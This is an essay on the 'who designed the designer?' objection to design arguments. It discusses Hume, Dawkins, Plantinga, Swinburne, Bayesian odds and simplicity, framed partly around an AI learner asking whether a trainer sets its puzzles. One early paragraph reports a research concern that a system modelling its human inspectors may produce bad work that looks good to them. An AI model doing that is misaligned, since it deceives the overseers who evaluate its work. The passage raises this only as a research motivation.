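# Who designed the designer? The regress objection and the simplicity of designer hypotheses

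## The question and the terms it needs

A designer hypothesis is the claim that an agent acting for a purpose produced an object or a body of data. People have held such hypotheses about flint tools, living things and the universe as a whole. An old objection is that the designer seems to need explaining as much as the thing designed. David Hume pressed this objection in the eighteenth century when he asked what caused the designer. If a second designer explains the first, the second needs explaining too, and so on. This series is the designer regress.

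Suppose a computer system receives a series of puzzles and solves what it can. Nothing in its data mentions where the puzzles come from. The early ones take a few steps, the later ones take dozens, and the difficulty never drops. Should the system conclude that someone sets the puzzles? A person with a brain, a language and some reason for wanting puzzles solved would be far more complicated than any of the puzzles. Would such a person explain the rising difficulty, or would the system have replaced it with something much harder to explain?

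A learner is any system that forms hypotheses about the data it receives. A trainer is whoever chooses the learner's tasks, task order and rewards. A trainer hypothesis is a designer hypothesis that a learner applies to its own tasks and rewards.

Asked about the universe instead of the puzzles, the question is the old one about God. In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins argues against the claim that a superhuman, supernatural intelligence deliberately designed and created the universe. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, quoted by the philosophers Dougherty and Gage in *New Atheist Approaches to Religion*, objects that a designer "only raises the unanswerable question of who designed the designer". The trainer case differs because a trainer is one inhabitant of a world that contains many other things, and everyone except the learner may know where trainers come from.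 God, on this hypothesis, accounts for the whole of that world, so nothing in it could account for God.

The puzzle case matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would restrict a system's subject matter to keep it ignorant of people, and perhaps of itself. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge more work on systems that do not model people, partly because a system that knows what its human inspectors approve of may produce bad work that looks good to them. But they concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them, which a capable enough learner might pick up.

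### Prior, likelihood and odds

Bayes' rule determines how confident the learner should be in a hypothesis after seeing the data. It combines the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data come in, with the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

In ordinary English, "likelihood" suggests the probability of the hypothesis, but here it means the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures for 2000 to show how much a conditional probability can change when its terms are swapped. Of some 16.6 million people aged 75 or over, about 1.36 million died that year, so a randomly chosen person of that age had a probability of about 0.08 of dying. There were 2.4 million deaths in the whole population, so a randomly chosen person who died had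 a probability of about 0.57 of being 75 or over. Anyone who infers "if the puzzles get harder, there is probably a trainer" from "a trainer would probably make the puzzles harder" has confused the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis.

For comparing two hypotheses, the handiest version of the rule uses odds, that is, the ratio of one probability to the other. Write T for the trainer hypothesis, N for a rival and E for the data:

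P(T given E) / P(N given E) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(E given T) / P(E given N)]

The left side gives the odds after taking the data into account. The first bracket holds the prior odds, and the second holds the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better T predicts the data than N does.

The numbers in this example are invented. The learner has seen five puzzles, each harder than the one before. Under N, the puzzles arrive in random order. Only one of the 120 possible orders runs from easiest to hardest, so the likelihood under N is 1/120. Under T, a trainer picks the order, and since trainers sometimes mix easy and hard tasks, we assume a likelihood of 1/2. The likelihood ratio is then 60. If the learner initially thought T a hundred times less probable than N, the odds move from 1:100 to 60:100. If T and N are the only possibilities, T now has a probability of 0.375. Suppose a sixth puzzle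 arrives, harder than the rest, and the likelihood under T stays at 1/2. Six puzzles have 720 possible orders, so the likelihood ratio rises to 360 and the probability of T to about 0.78.

The trainer hypothesis, T, quickly beats random order, but random order is easy to beat because it makes a rising series improbable. On a third hypothesis, R, a mechanical counter raises the difficulty at every step with nobody behind it. R gives the rising series a probability of 1, so the data favour R over T by two to one, and on these assumptions a longer series would not change that ratio. Whether the learner believes in a trainer or a counter depends almost entirely on the priors.

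This happens often. As the encyclopedia's article observes, people who disagree about the prior probability of a hypothesis can still agree on how well it predicts the data, in which case they disagree only about the prior. The odds form also implies that a low prior settles little until one knows how the rival hypotheses fare. Gage says in a note to *Is the God Hypothesis improbable?* that theism could still be very likely if the naturalistic explanation were even worse.

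### Probable, enlightening, ultimate

When people are asked whether a designer "explains" something, they may want the explanation to be probable, to improve their understanding, or to leave nothing further to explain. An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail the others.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton (2000) calls an explanation "likely" when it is probable and "lovely" when it would, if correct, make a great deal intelligible. He often used the example of explaining that smoking opium puts people to sleep because opium has a "dormative power", which is very likely to be correct but provides very little understanding. The learner could do the same by supposing that the puzzles get harder because their source tends to produce harder puzzles, and it would hardly ever be wrong. It could also produce a lovely but unlikely explanation,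 such as a detailed story in which a trainer is preparing it for a tournament next month. If true, the story would make sense of the puzzles' order, subject and timing, but the data give no particular reason to believe it.

Lipton thought that loveliness and likeliness usually occur together, and that scientists use the first as a guide to the second. He allowed that this needs defending, since a critic could accept the match but say that scientific inference depends on something other than explanation. For example, precise predictions give a hypothesis strong support as a consequence of the probability calculus.

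How much understanding an explanation gives also depends on which alternative the question contrasts with what happened. In Lipton's example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose instead of falling, but not why it rose instead of breaking the glass. Similarly, the existence of a trainer may explain why the puzzles get harder instead of coming in shuffled order, but may not explain why they are about numbers instead of shapes.

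An ultimate explanation is one whose starting point has no further explanation. Very few explanations are ultimate. In his book on the subject, quoted in Apologetics 315's *Book Review* (2010), Lipton considers an argument that only an ultimate explanation could explain anything. The argument assumes that only something already understood can explain anything, and that a thing can be understood only if something else explains it. Every explanation would then require another, without end, and nobody would ever have explained anything. Lipton rejects the first assumption, replying that "explanations need not themselves be understood." A doctor who traces a fever to an infection has explained the fever, even if nobody knows where the infection came from.

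The same point applies to designers. Dougherty and Gage note that a human being has more unexplained function than a hammer, at least until someone explains human beings, yet people still appeal to humans to explain hammers. A toolmaker is a good explanation of a hammer but far from an ultimate one, and the same is true of the trainer as an explanation. It remains open whether this is also true of a designer of the whole universe, or whether someone who posits one takes on the heavier burden of giving an ultimate explanation.

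"Who designed the designer?" can therefore mean at least two things. Someone asking it may want to know the designer's origin, which bears on whether the explanation is ultimate. Or they may be objecting that one does not explain a complicated thing by citing another at least as complicated, which bears on whether the explanation is probable or enlightening. Dougherty and Gage separate these and concentrate on the objection. They think the request for an origin no longer applies if God is a necessary being, one that could not have failed to exist.

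Not all theists take that view of God. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that God exists by logical necessity, while the philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that God's existence is a brute fact, meaning it has no explanation. Plantinga also insists, as Dougherty and Gage report, that every explanation has to end somewhere, whether it comes from a theist or a naturalist (someone who thinks the natural world is all there is). Both sides can accept this. They disagree about which stopping point is better, which is usually judged by simplicity.

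### What "simple" can mean

Most philosophers think that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. A theory is syntactically simple, or elegant, if it has few and concise basic principles. It is ontologically simple, or parsimonious, if it posits few things. Parsimony can be measured by counting individual things (quantitative parsimony) or kinds of thing (qualitative parsimony).

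A theory can be simple by one of these measures and not by another. When astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had knowingly observed it, they enlarged their ontology by one planet but kept their theory elegant, because they could explain disturbances in the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Similarly, a multiverse, a vast collection of universes that includes ours, contains an enormous number of universes but possibly few kinds of thing. Dawkins relies on roughly this count of kinds when he calls the multiverse simple despite its extravagant number of universes.

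Philosophers disagree about whether the number of individuals should count at all in judging a hypothesis's simplicity. David Lewis thought it should not. Dougherty and Gage illustrate his view by saying that it would be odd, before examining a brain, to prefer the hypothesis that it has some number of cells to the hypothesis that it has one more. Counting kinds is also difficult, because we must first decide what a kind is. The encyclopedia's article raises the questions of whether a new subatomic particle, made of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, is a new kind of thing, and whether a broad division, such as that between mind and matter, should count more than one between two sorts of spider.

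A learner that posits a trainer adds one thing to its theory. It also adds a new kind of thing, an agent, if it has met only puzzles and doesn't already know of other agents. But the principle "someone is teaching me" might replace a dozen separate regularities about order, topic and reward, which would make the theory more elegant. One can calculate simplicity in this last sense as description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a fixed language.

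There is also a case for counting only what a theory leaves unexplained. The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer has proposed replacing Occam's razor, the maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity, with a "Laser" that applies only to *fundamental* entities and sets no limit on derivative ones. Gage similarly compares theism and naturalism by the brute facts each contains. In their chapter, he and Dougherty take logic as their model. Every system of logic has infinitely many theorems, so logicians judge a system's economy by its axioms.

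Whichever sense one picks, one can prefer a simpler theory in the belief that it is more likely to be true, or merely because it makes sense to work with it first. Only the belief about truth justifies a simplicity prior, a rule that gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probability, because a scientist can start with the simpler theory for convenience and have no opinion about how likely it is to be true.

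"Simple" can describe either a hypothesis or the thing the hypothesis is about. A hypothesis stated in one short sentence can be about something with a trillion parts. Dougherty and Gage think Dawkins is less concerned with how complicated the God hypothesis is than with how complicated God would be.

Dawkins adds a difficulty by often treating "complex" and "improbable" as interchangeable. He writes, in a passage that Gage quotes, that any intelligent, calculating agent would have to be "highly improbable in the same statistical sense" as the things it is supposed to explain. This usage goes back to *The Blind Watchmaker*, his earlier book on evolution, where he counts a thing as complex if it has many parts, if chance alone would be unlikely to arrange them that way, and if together they achieve some end. Improbability is therefore part of the definition, but only improbability relative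 to the chance assembly of parts. A schoolteacher is highly improbable in that sense, yet a child's guess that a teacher set the homework is not improbable. To conclude that a thing probably does not exist because chance would be unlikely to assemble it, one needs a further premise about how it would have come to be, or about whether it came to be at all. Dougherty and Gage decline to use the word "improbable" when they reconstruct Dawkins's argument. They say that if he really means improbability, his argument is in danger of circularity, since the improbability of God is what he sets out to prove.

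## Hume's question of what caused the designer

The best-known statement of the regress objection is in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. Three characters argue about how much people can learn about God by reasoning. Cleanthes infers a designer from the order in nature, because nature seems to resemble houses and machines, which owe their order to human minds. Demea holds that God's nature is beyond human understanding. Philo, a sceptic, spends most of the book attacking Cleanthes's inference.

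Dancy (1995), in *‘For Here the Author is Annihilated’*, advises against treating Philo as Hume's spokesman, as readers tend to do because Philo has the dominant voice. Dancy points out that Philo appears to accept the design argument in Part XII after attacking it for ten parts, and that Cleanthes and Demea sometimes express opinions that Hume held. In Part IV, for example, Cleanthes's defence of the designer is close to something Hume had written in his own name.

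Part IV opens with Demea and Cleanthes arguing over whether a mind without parts would be a mind at all. Philo then turns to the kind of mind Cleanthes believes in, one with distinct ideas. He challenges the assumption that God planned the world before making it, as an architect plans a house.

### A world of ideas and a world of objects

Philo calls this plan an "ideal world", meaning a world made of ideas. He asks what anyone gains by tracing the material world back to it, and looks for an answer first in reason and then in experience.

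He uses "reason" to mean reasoning that does not rely on observation. He doubts that such reasoning can establish anything about causes. But if it can, he thinks it shows that "a mental world, or universe of ideas, requires a cause as much" as a world of objects does, and that two worlds with similar arrangements need similar causes. The plan of a twelve-room house shows twelve rooms in the same positions. Anyone who thinks the arrangement of the rooms in the house needs explaining should think the same about their arrangement in the plan.

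We have no experience of worlds being made, but Philo thinks we have small samples of both an ideal world and a material one. Our own minds resemble the first, and the bodies of plants and animals resemble the second. Thought depends on many delicate causes. Age, health, weather, food, company and books all alter what a person thinks, and nobody thinks in exactly the same way at two different times. As far as Philo can judge, living bodies are no more delicate than thought. Experience therefore gives him no reason to believe that minds need less explaining than bodies do.

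If order always needs a cause, Cleanthes must trace the ideal world to another ideal world, and so on without end. Philo compares this to the story of the Indian philosopher who rested the world on an elephant and then had to find something for the elephant to stand on. If Cleanthes would rather stop at the first designer, Philo asks, "Why not stop at the material world?" He adds that anyone who supposes the material world contains the principle of its own order is in effect calling it God, and so reaches God sooner.

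Cleanthes could say that God's ideas fall into order by their own nature. Philo replies that the parts of the material world might do so too. We have experience of ideas that arrange themselves without any known cause, but we have much more experience of matter doing it, whenever a plant grows or an animal reproduces. We also know of disorder in both, in the thoughts of the mad and in bodies that decay. None of this suggests that order belongs more naturally to minds than to matter.

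Another answer is that God has a rational faculty, which keeps the divine ideas in order. Philo compares this to the habits of the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle, who said that bread nourished people by its nutritive faculty and that senna, a laxative, purged them by its purgative faculty. Lipton's "dormative power" of opium has the same fault of naming the thing that needs explaining and presenting the name as a cause. Philo says one could just as well credit matter with a faculty of order and proportion. He thinks both answers are learned ways of confessing ignorance, and that the one about God has no advantage except that it suits popular prejudice.

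### What Philo has to establish

Speaks (2006), in *Hume's criticism of the design argument*, takes Philo's point to be that a designer adds no real explanation. He suggests comparing it with the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm's proof of God's existence. Gaunilo argued that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion, without identifying the faulty step. Similarly, Philo does not say which premise of the design argument is false, but challenges Cleanthes to find a principle that leads from the world to a designer but not from that designer to another.

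*The Dialogical And Logical Structure Of A Strategy* (2002) criticizes Philo much more strongly. It argues that he never derives the regress, because similarities between human thought and animal bodies are little guide to how a divine mind compares with the material world. It also argues that he doesn't show an endless series would be a problem, since the question of what caused a given designer always has a correct answer, the next designer in the series. It adds that he cannot infer that matter orders itself from the fact that it conceivably could.

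The complaint about human thought has less force against Philo here because Cleanthes inferred his designer by comparing it to human minds, so he can hardly reject them as samples. Philo also doesn't need an actual endless series, or proof that matter orders itself. He concludes only that if it is reasonable to stop at an unexplained mind, it is equally reasonable to stop at an unexplained world. This assumes that no difference between the two makes the mind a better place to stop, and Philo supports that assumption only by looking for such a difference and not finding one. Theists have since proposed some, including God's necessary existence, although in Part IX Cleanthes himself asks why the material universe could not exist necessarily.

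A designer may also not need a plan as elaborate as the world. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought it would, and wrote of a "cosmic blueprint" at least as complex as the laws and initial conditions of the universe. *The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* finds several unsupported assumptions in Smart's version of the objection. A designer might work without a blueprint, as a spider does by instinct or a child does in play. A blueprint might also be far simpler than its product. Rule 30, for example, a short rule for colouring rows of cells, generates very complicated patterns. Even when an architect has an intricate plan in mind, nobody supposes that another architect must have put it there.

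These points block the step from a designer to a second designer, but they do less to justify positing the first. If a short rule is enough to generate the laws of nature, a naturalist can posit the rule without a mind that thinks of it. A designer who works by instinct lacks the foresight that made a mind seem a good explanation of order. The architect's plan does have causes, such as training, a client's wishes and the sight of other buildings, although none of them is an architect's plan for that plan.

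### Cleanthes's reply and Philo's rejoinder

Cleanthes thinks the objection is easy to answer. In ordinary life, people name the cause of an event without knowing what caused that cause, and nobody objects. Philosophers could not accept a stricter rule, since they admit that ultimate causes are unknown. Cleanthes says that everything in nature points to an intelligent author, and if Philo asks what caused that author, he neither knows nor cares: "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my enquiry."

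This passage resembles Hume's own view. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argues that science can at most trace many particular effects to a few general causes. He lists elasticity, gravity, the cohesion of parts and the communication of motion by impulse as probably the last causes we shall ever discover. He thinks we cannot know what causes these, so on this view all of physics rests on unexplained causes.

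Many later philosophers have been content with Cleanthes's reply. William Lane Craig, for instance, uses a version of it to defend the design argument. *The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* accepts the reply but argues that it settles less than Craig supposes. An unexplained designer is not an absolute shortcoming of the design hypothesis, which would count against it whatever the alternatives were. But it may still be a comparative shortcoming if a plausible rival does not have the same problem. The paper's example of a rival is Bertrand Russell's view that the universe is "just there".

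Russell and Cleanthes each leave one thing unexplained. Russell stops at the universe, and Cleanthes stops at a designer who explains the universe. To prefer Cleanthes's position, one would need to show that it is better to leave the designer unexplained than the universe.

In his reply to Cleanthes, which discussions of the exchange often omit, Philo grants that "naturalists" (people who study nature) rightly explain particular effects by more general causes, even if those general causes remain inexplicable. But he says they never "thought it satisfactory to explain a particular effect by a particular cause" that was just as hard to account for. Someone who does so only postpones the difficulty, and might as well have stopped at the effect itself.

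Gravity and a designer differ as explanations in how much they leave unexplained. The tides and the moon's orbit are separate puzzles until one traces both to gravity. Gravity may itself need explaining, but that is one puzzle instead of two, and once gravity also accounts for falling stones and the paths of comets, it replaces four. Explaining an ordered world by an ordered mind only exchanges one puzzle for another. If the plan in the mind has as much order as the world, the new puzzle is also no smaller, whether its size is judged intuitively or measured in bits.

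So Philo is not asking for an ultimate explanation, and Cleanthes's reply does not touch him. He is asking what has improved.

### Tractors on another planet

In *The Dawkins Confusion*, a review of *The God Delusion*, Plantinga imagines explorers on a distant planet who find objects that look and work just like tractors. Their leader concludes that intelligent beings built them. A first-year philosophy student objects that this explains nothing, because the builders would have to be at least as complex as the tractors. Plantinga rejects the objection. He argues that the leader can properly explain one complex thing by another, because the leader was trying to explain these tractors, not how organised complexity arises at all.

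Plantinga thinks Dawkins makes the same mistake as the student. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins considers the suggestion that God made the first DNA and protein machinery, and replies that to invoke a designer here is "to explain precisely nothing", since it leaves the designer's origin unexplained. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this reply as devastating as Philo's refutation of Cleanthes. But a general rule that an explanation must account for the origin of whatever it invokes would forbid the leader's inference, which is obviously good.

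The tractors are also a problem for Philo's rejoinder if we take it literally. The explorers explain a particular effect, the tractors, by a particular cause, their builders, with no idea how the builders came to exist. Hume gives a similar case in the *Enquiry*, where a man finds a watch on a desert island and concludes that people had been there. Astronomers also posited a particular cause when they posited Neptune, and they could not have said why there should be a planet in that place.

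Philo could reply that the finder of the watch already knows from experience that people make watches. Hume holds that inferring a maker depends on such experience, so the finder is applying a general rule to a new case. The explorers have the same sort of experience with tractors. They also know that evolution produced toolmakers on Earth, so the builders are less mysterious than tractors without builders would be. Nobody has comparable experience of universes and their designers, or knows how such a designer might arise. The tractor example therefore shows that an unexplained designer can explain something, but it leaves open whether a designer of the universe does.

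Plantinga applies the example more narrowly, to God as the creator of life on Earth. At least on the surface, he disagrees with the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In a remark quoted in *Dawkins’s Gambit, Hume’s Aroma, and God’s Simplicity* (Wielenberg, 2009), Nagel wrote that a natural being with a super-body and a super-brain would be "no advance" as an explanation of life on Earth. Yet the tractor-builders presumably have bodies and brains, and learning about them is still an advance on not knowing where the tractors came from. Whether such an explanation is an advance depends on what one wants to know. A biologist who discovered that visitors had brought the first cells to Earth would learn something extraordinary about the history of life here, but would still not know how life begins.

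### Molecules and laws of nature

In *The Argument from Design*, Swinburne (1968) answers Philo's rejoinder by siding with Cleanthes, whose reply he regards as obviously correct. He denies that scientists have ever refused to postulate a cause because it was as mysterious as its effect. Scientists could explain the existence and behaviour of molecules no better than they could explain the observable facts of chemistry and physics, but they were right to postulate molecules because doing so gave a neat and simple explanation of many of those facts.

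This answer would work against someone who rejected every unexplained cause, but Philo accepts some. Swinburne quotes Philo's complaint about particular causes but omits the words just before it, where Philo approves of general causes that nobody can explain. Molecules seem to be general causes of this sort, since a single kind of thing, behaving in a few characteristic ways, explains what would otherwise be many separate puzzles.

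Elsewhere in the paper, Swinburne gives a reason for thinking that a designer does something similar. He argues from the fact that things obey laws of nature rather than from eyes and wings, because he accepts that Darwin explained such arrangements of parts. Scientists explain a law by deriving it from a more general one, so they cannot explain the most general laws. But we also explain some regularities by citing a person's free choice, as when a singer produces the notes of a song. If an agent is responsible for the laws of nature, every scientific explanation is ultimately an explanation by choice, and we need one kind of explanation instead of two. On this view, the designer is a single being, but its effects are as general as anything could be, so we cannot classify it using Philo's contrast between particular and general causes.

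Still, using fewer kinds of explanation can leave just as much unexplained. Suppose gravity weakens with the square of the distance because the agent chose this. Unless something about the agent made this choice more likely than choosing an inverse-cube law, the choice is as puzzling as the law was, and every further law adds another choice. The ideal world would then match the material world item by item, as Philo said. To avoid this, Swinburne needs an agent whose character gives us some reason to expect the laws we find. In 1968 he relies on the analogy between natural laws and the regular things that people produce. He says that his argument depends entirely on how strong that analogy is, but he declines to assess it.

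### Useful and idle causes

The question of what caused the designer can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that someone who cites a designer has not given an ultimate explanation unless the designer needs no explanation. Neither the tractor example nor the molecule example counts against this, and Cleanthes concedes it when he says he does not know the cause of his deity. By itself, this conclusion does little to weaken the case for a designer, because, as Plantinga observes, a materialist has no explanation of why there are elementary particles either.

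A cause can explain its effects even if it is itself unexplained, as the tractors and the watch show, so it is not true as a general rule that an unexplained designer explains nothing. A narrower objection still applies to causes that we describe only by their effects. If all we can say about the designer is that it was able and willing to make exactly this world, then citing it explains no more than saying that senna purges because it has a purgative faculty.

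Swinburne accepts the principle behind this complaint, although he uses it against a different objection. In the *Enquiry*, Hume advises us to ascribe to a cause only those qualities that are sufficient to produce its effect. Swinburne replies that following this advice would end science, since a scientist who told us only that the cause of E had "E-producing characteristics" would add nothing to our knowledge. To explain something, we have to say more about the cause than that it could produce the effect. We can then test this further claim by looking for evidence of the cause outside the effect, or by working out what else we should observe if the cause is real.

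The explorers can do both. They can search for workshops, fuel stores and roads, and they can estimate the builders' height from the position of the seats. Astronomers calculated where Neptune should be and in 1846 found it there with a telescope. In Swinburne's example of molecules, scientists first posit something like tiny billiard balls to explain why gases press on the walls of their containers, then use them to explain facts of chemistry that have nothing to do with pressure. His example of a failure is the aether, an elastic solid that nineteenth-century physicists posited to carry light. Light turned out to travel so differently from waves in ordinary solids that physicists had to give the aether many peculiar properties, and they concluded that the argument for its existence was very weak.

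It is harder to say what else we should observe if the universe has a designer. *Hume's Objections to the Design Argument (Part Two)* (2017), which follows J. C. A. Gaskin's reading of the *Dialogues*, allows that we could justifiably go beyond the laws of nature to God if doing so gave us more insight into them, but finds little or no predictive potential in the hypothesis. Swinburne offers something like a prediction when he argues for one designer over several. He thinks several gods would have left different workmanship in different regions, perhaps an inverse-square law of gravitation in one and a slightly different law in another. Finding the same law in a newly observed galaxy would therefore favour a single god over several, but not over uniform laws with no god behind them, since we would expect the same law everywhere in either case.

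A theist may do better with evidence from outside the design argument. Swinburne separates that argument from the rest of the case for Christianity only to examine its structure, and he admits that doing so is somewhat unnatural. If another argument gave us reason to believe in God and to expect that God would want an orderly world, we would know more about the designer than that it produced the order. Philo could still ask what caused God, but he could no longer object that God explains order only in the way a "purgative faculty" explains why senna purges.

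## Dawkins's argument that a designer is improbable, and Plantinga's replies

Philo complained that positing a designer leaves us no better off. Dawkins thinks it leaves us worse off, because anything able to design the world would be so improbable that it almost certainly does not exist. He calls this argument the Ultimate Boeing 747 Gambit.

The name alludes to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who reportedly compared the chance of life arising on Earth by natural means with the chance that a hurricane in a scrapyard would assemble a Boeing 747. Dawkins thinks the comparison doesn't apply to evolution, because natural selection builds an eye through many small improvements, but he thinks it does apply to God. Theists deny that God evolved or was designed, which in Dawkins's view leaves only luck to explain God's existence. Wielenberg quotes his remark that "God tries to have his free lunch and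 be it too."

Dawkins stops the regress where theists do, at a single designer that nothing else designed, and asks how probable that designer is. He needs this step because a regress of designers, even an infinite one, does not by itself make any of them improbable. In *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God*, Dawkins (2006) argues that a simple thing can end a regress but a complex thing cannot, because it needs an explanation of its own. He is confident that whatever physicists trace everything back to, perhaps a quantum fluctuation or a singularity, will be simple.

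Dawkins does allow designers as short-term explanations. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel speculated that aliens had seeded the Earth with bacteria sent by rocket. If they did, Dawkins says, the aliens must have evolved from something simpler. He adds that intelligent things always come late in the history of the universe, so none of them can have designed it. He is generalising from the minds we know, all of which have brains and ancestors. This counts against a designer who belongs to the universe, but against God only if God's mind would have to arise in the way ours did.

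### Two reconstructions

Dawkins summarizes his argument in six points at the end of a chapter of *The God Delusion*, and Craig (2007) reproduces the summary in *#1 Richard Dawkins’ Argument for Atheism in The God Delusion*. Dawkins concedes that it is tempting to explain apparent design by real design, but says that the designer hypothesis "immediately raises the larger problem of who designed the designer". He then turns to natural selection and to the hope of an equally good theory in physics. It is not obvious how these points lead to the conclusion that there is almost certainly no God, and philosophers have filled in the missing steps differently.

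Wielenberg does it in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If God exists, God explains by design all the complex things in nature, and nothing outside God explains God.
2. Anything that explains those things by design is at least as complex as they are.
3. So if God exists, God is at least as complex as they are and has no outside explanation.
4. It is very improbable that there is anything so complex with no outside explanation.
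5. So it is very improbable that God exists.

Dougherty and Gage build the argument on a principle about explanation instead. On their version, nothing can be explained by something more complex than itself. God would be more complex than the apparently designed features of the world, so God does not explain them. To get from there to the conclusion that God almost certainly does not exist, they add a premise that this follows as long as natural explanations are possible and there are no other good arguments for God.

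They point out that if the principle were true, an atheist would need only a possible natural explanation of life or of the laws of physics, not a plausible or detailed one, because the design hypothesis would already have failed. No observation could change this, since the principle is about explanation in general. In his later chapter, Gage softens the principle to the claim that a more complex explanation is merely not a good one, which he regards as a favour to Dawkins.

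The harsher wording has ample support in passages Gage collects, where Dawkins calls God "a failure to explain" and says that the theist's account of the laws of physics has made no headway. Dougherty and Gage's version also includes natural explanations, which Dawkins discusses at length and Wielenberg's five steps omit.

But Dawkins cannot consistently hold the principle they attribute to him. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, he says that the origin of an airliner is no great mystery, because humans built it. On the same page he describes each of us as a machine like an airliner, "only much more complicated". So he rightly explains an airliner by citing something more complex, but he objects to stopping at something complex that nothing else explains. Wielenberg's version includes this objection and reaches a conclusion about probability without the extra premise. That premise is hard to believe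 anyway, since a pebble on a beach may exist without explaining anything of interest. Wielenberg's reconstruction fits the text better, although natural selection needs to be added back.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Dawkins often says that a designer must be *at least* as improbable as the thing designed, but that claim is too weak for his purpose. Suppose that chance would produce some feature of the world one time in a billion, that the prior probability of God is also one in a billion, and that God would be certain to produce the feature. Once we observe the feature, the odds between God and chance are about 1:1. Now suppose Darwin shows that natural processes would produce it half the time. The odds on God drop to about one to 500 million. The low prior contributes to this result, but most of the drop comes from the better rival explanation. The numbers are invented, but the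 pattern fits Dawkins's remark in his 2006 essay that the best estimate of the probability of divine creation "dropped steeply in 1859", when Darwin published *The Origin of Species*.

The argument is therefore weakest where Dawkins cannot appeal to natural selection. Several constants of physics seem to lie within the narrow limits that life requires. Plantinga gives the example of gravity. If it were slightly stronger, all stars would be blue giants, and if it were slightly weaker, all would be red dwarfs. Life could not develop in either case. Dawkins replies that a God who set the constants would be at least as improbable as the settings. If God is exactly as improbable, design and unaided chance are again equally probable. To show that design is the worse explanation, Dawkins needs either a rival explanation, for which he proposes a multiverse, or a reason to think that the designer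 is much more improbable than the settings. He believes the designer's complexity is such a reason.

### Must a designer be as complex as its product?

Dawkins defines a complicated thing as one with "some quality, specifiable in advance", that it would be very unlikely to acquire by chance alone. He reaches this definition by trial and error. He first considers whether a complex thing is one with many different parts. A car has them, and a blancmange, whose two halves are just alike, does not. But Mont Blanc has them too, and he does not want to call it complex. He next tries the idea that chance would be unlikely to arrange a complex thing's parts as they are. Someone who jumbled the parts of an airliner would almost never get a working Boeing, but they would almost never get the same scrap heap twice either, so this would make every scrap heap complex. The airliner differs from the scrap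 heaps because we can say beforehand what it has to do. Similarly, the 4,096 positions of his bicycle lock are equally unlikely to come up at random, but the manufacturer has chosen one of them to open it. In living things the quality is proficiency, for example at flying or simply at staying alive.

Plantinga quotes the definition of complexity that refers to the arrangement of parts, and objects that God is a spirit and has no parts, so God is not complex by Dawkins's own standard. He adds in a note that the persons of the Trinity are not parts of some further being. But Dawkins tries out the definition Plantinga quotes and then improves it, and his final version does not mention parts. It counts a thing as complex if it has a quality that we can specify in advance and that the thing is unlikely to have acquired by chance. We can specify in advance the ability to design a universe, and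 nobody thinks a being would acquire it by chance, so God looks complex on the final definition.

Plantinga could reply that Dawkins still suggests complexity may require many parts, but he hardly needs to. If calling God complex means only that chance would be unlikely to produce a being with God's abilities, theists can agree and still believe in God, just as a child can believe in a schoolteacher whom chance would never assemble.

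*The God Delusion* has a more direct argument that God would be complex. Dawkins writes that a God who continuously monitored and controlled every particle in the universe "cannot be simple", and that the same consciousness would also have to attend to the prayers of every human being. God may have no neurons or silicon chips, he says, but would need something far more elaborate than the largest brain or computer. He agrees with the theologian Keith Ward that God might be indivisible, as long as God is also "internally complex".

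This suggests that Dawkins is not thinking only of physical complexity. Wielenberg sees no reason to accept without argument that only a physical thing could design physical things. He finds some support in the text for the philosopher Gregory Ganssle's reading, on which God's mental life has a complex structure even if God has no body. Plantinga's point about parts does little to counter this reading, because a spirit that knows where every particle is seems to have at least as many distinct pieces of knowledge as there are particles, whether or not it has parts.

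The traditional reply, given by Aquinas following Augustine, is that God knows everything in a single timeless act, without working anything out. Dawkins's picture of a mind that attends to particles with one part and to prayers with another would then describe a very large human mind. Dougherty and Gage also suggest listing every property of God one can think of, including all the possible divisions of God's psychology, and then listing the attributes of everything in nature. They expect the list for God to be much shorter.

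God's list would be shorter, but only because it has the single entry "knows everything" instead of an entry for each thing known. Dawkins could ask why the contents of God's knowledge do not count. If they do, everything on the aardvark list also goes on God's list. *Playing fast and loose with complexity*, a critique of Dawkins, notes that his argument does not apply to conceptions of God that reduce most of God's complexity to the complexity of the physical universe. For instance, knowing a particle's position may just be a relation to that particle, which requires no separate picture of it in the mind. God's knowledge would then be complicated only because the things known are complicated.

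That might work for a God who watches the world, but it is harder to apply to one who designs it, since before the creation there are no particles to be related to. Here Dawkins needs Philo's claim that a planner's ideas must be as elaborate as the thing planned. But a short rule can generate a very elaborate pattern, so Dawkins has not justified his confidence that a designer must be as complex as its product. Gagnon (2013), in *An Improbable God Between Simplicity and Complexity*, asks what justifies any claim about the designer's own complexity. Dawkins's evidence is that brains and computers need many components to handle a lot of information. They are the only minds and calculators anyone has examined, but they are all physical, and the disagreement is about a nonphysical designer.

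### Neptune

If Dawkins is right that a designer would be more complex than the world, the principle that Dougherty and Gage attribute to him rules the designer out as an explanation of the world. They reply with the example of Neptune, which astronomers posited to explain a few small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune has an atmosphere, a climate, moons, a varied composition and an origin that itself needs explaining. It is much more complicated than the irregularities, but it was an excellent explanation of them.

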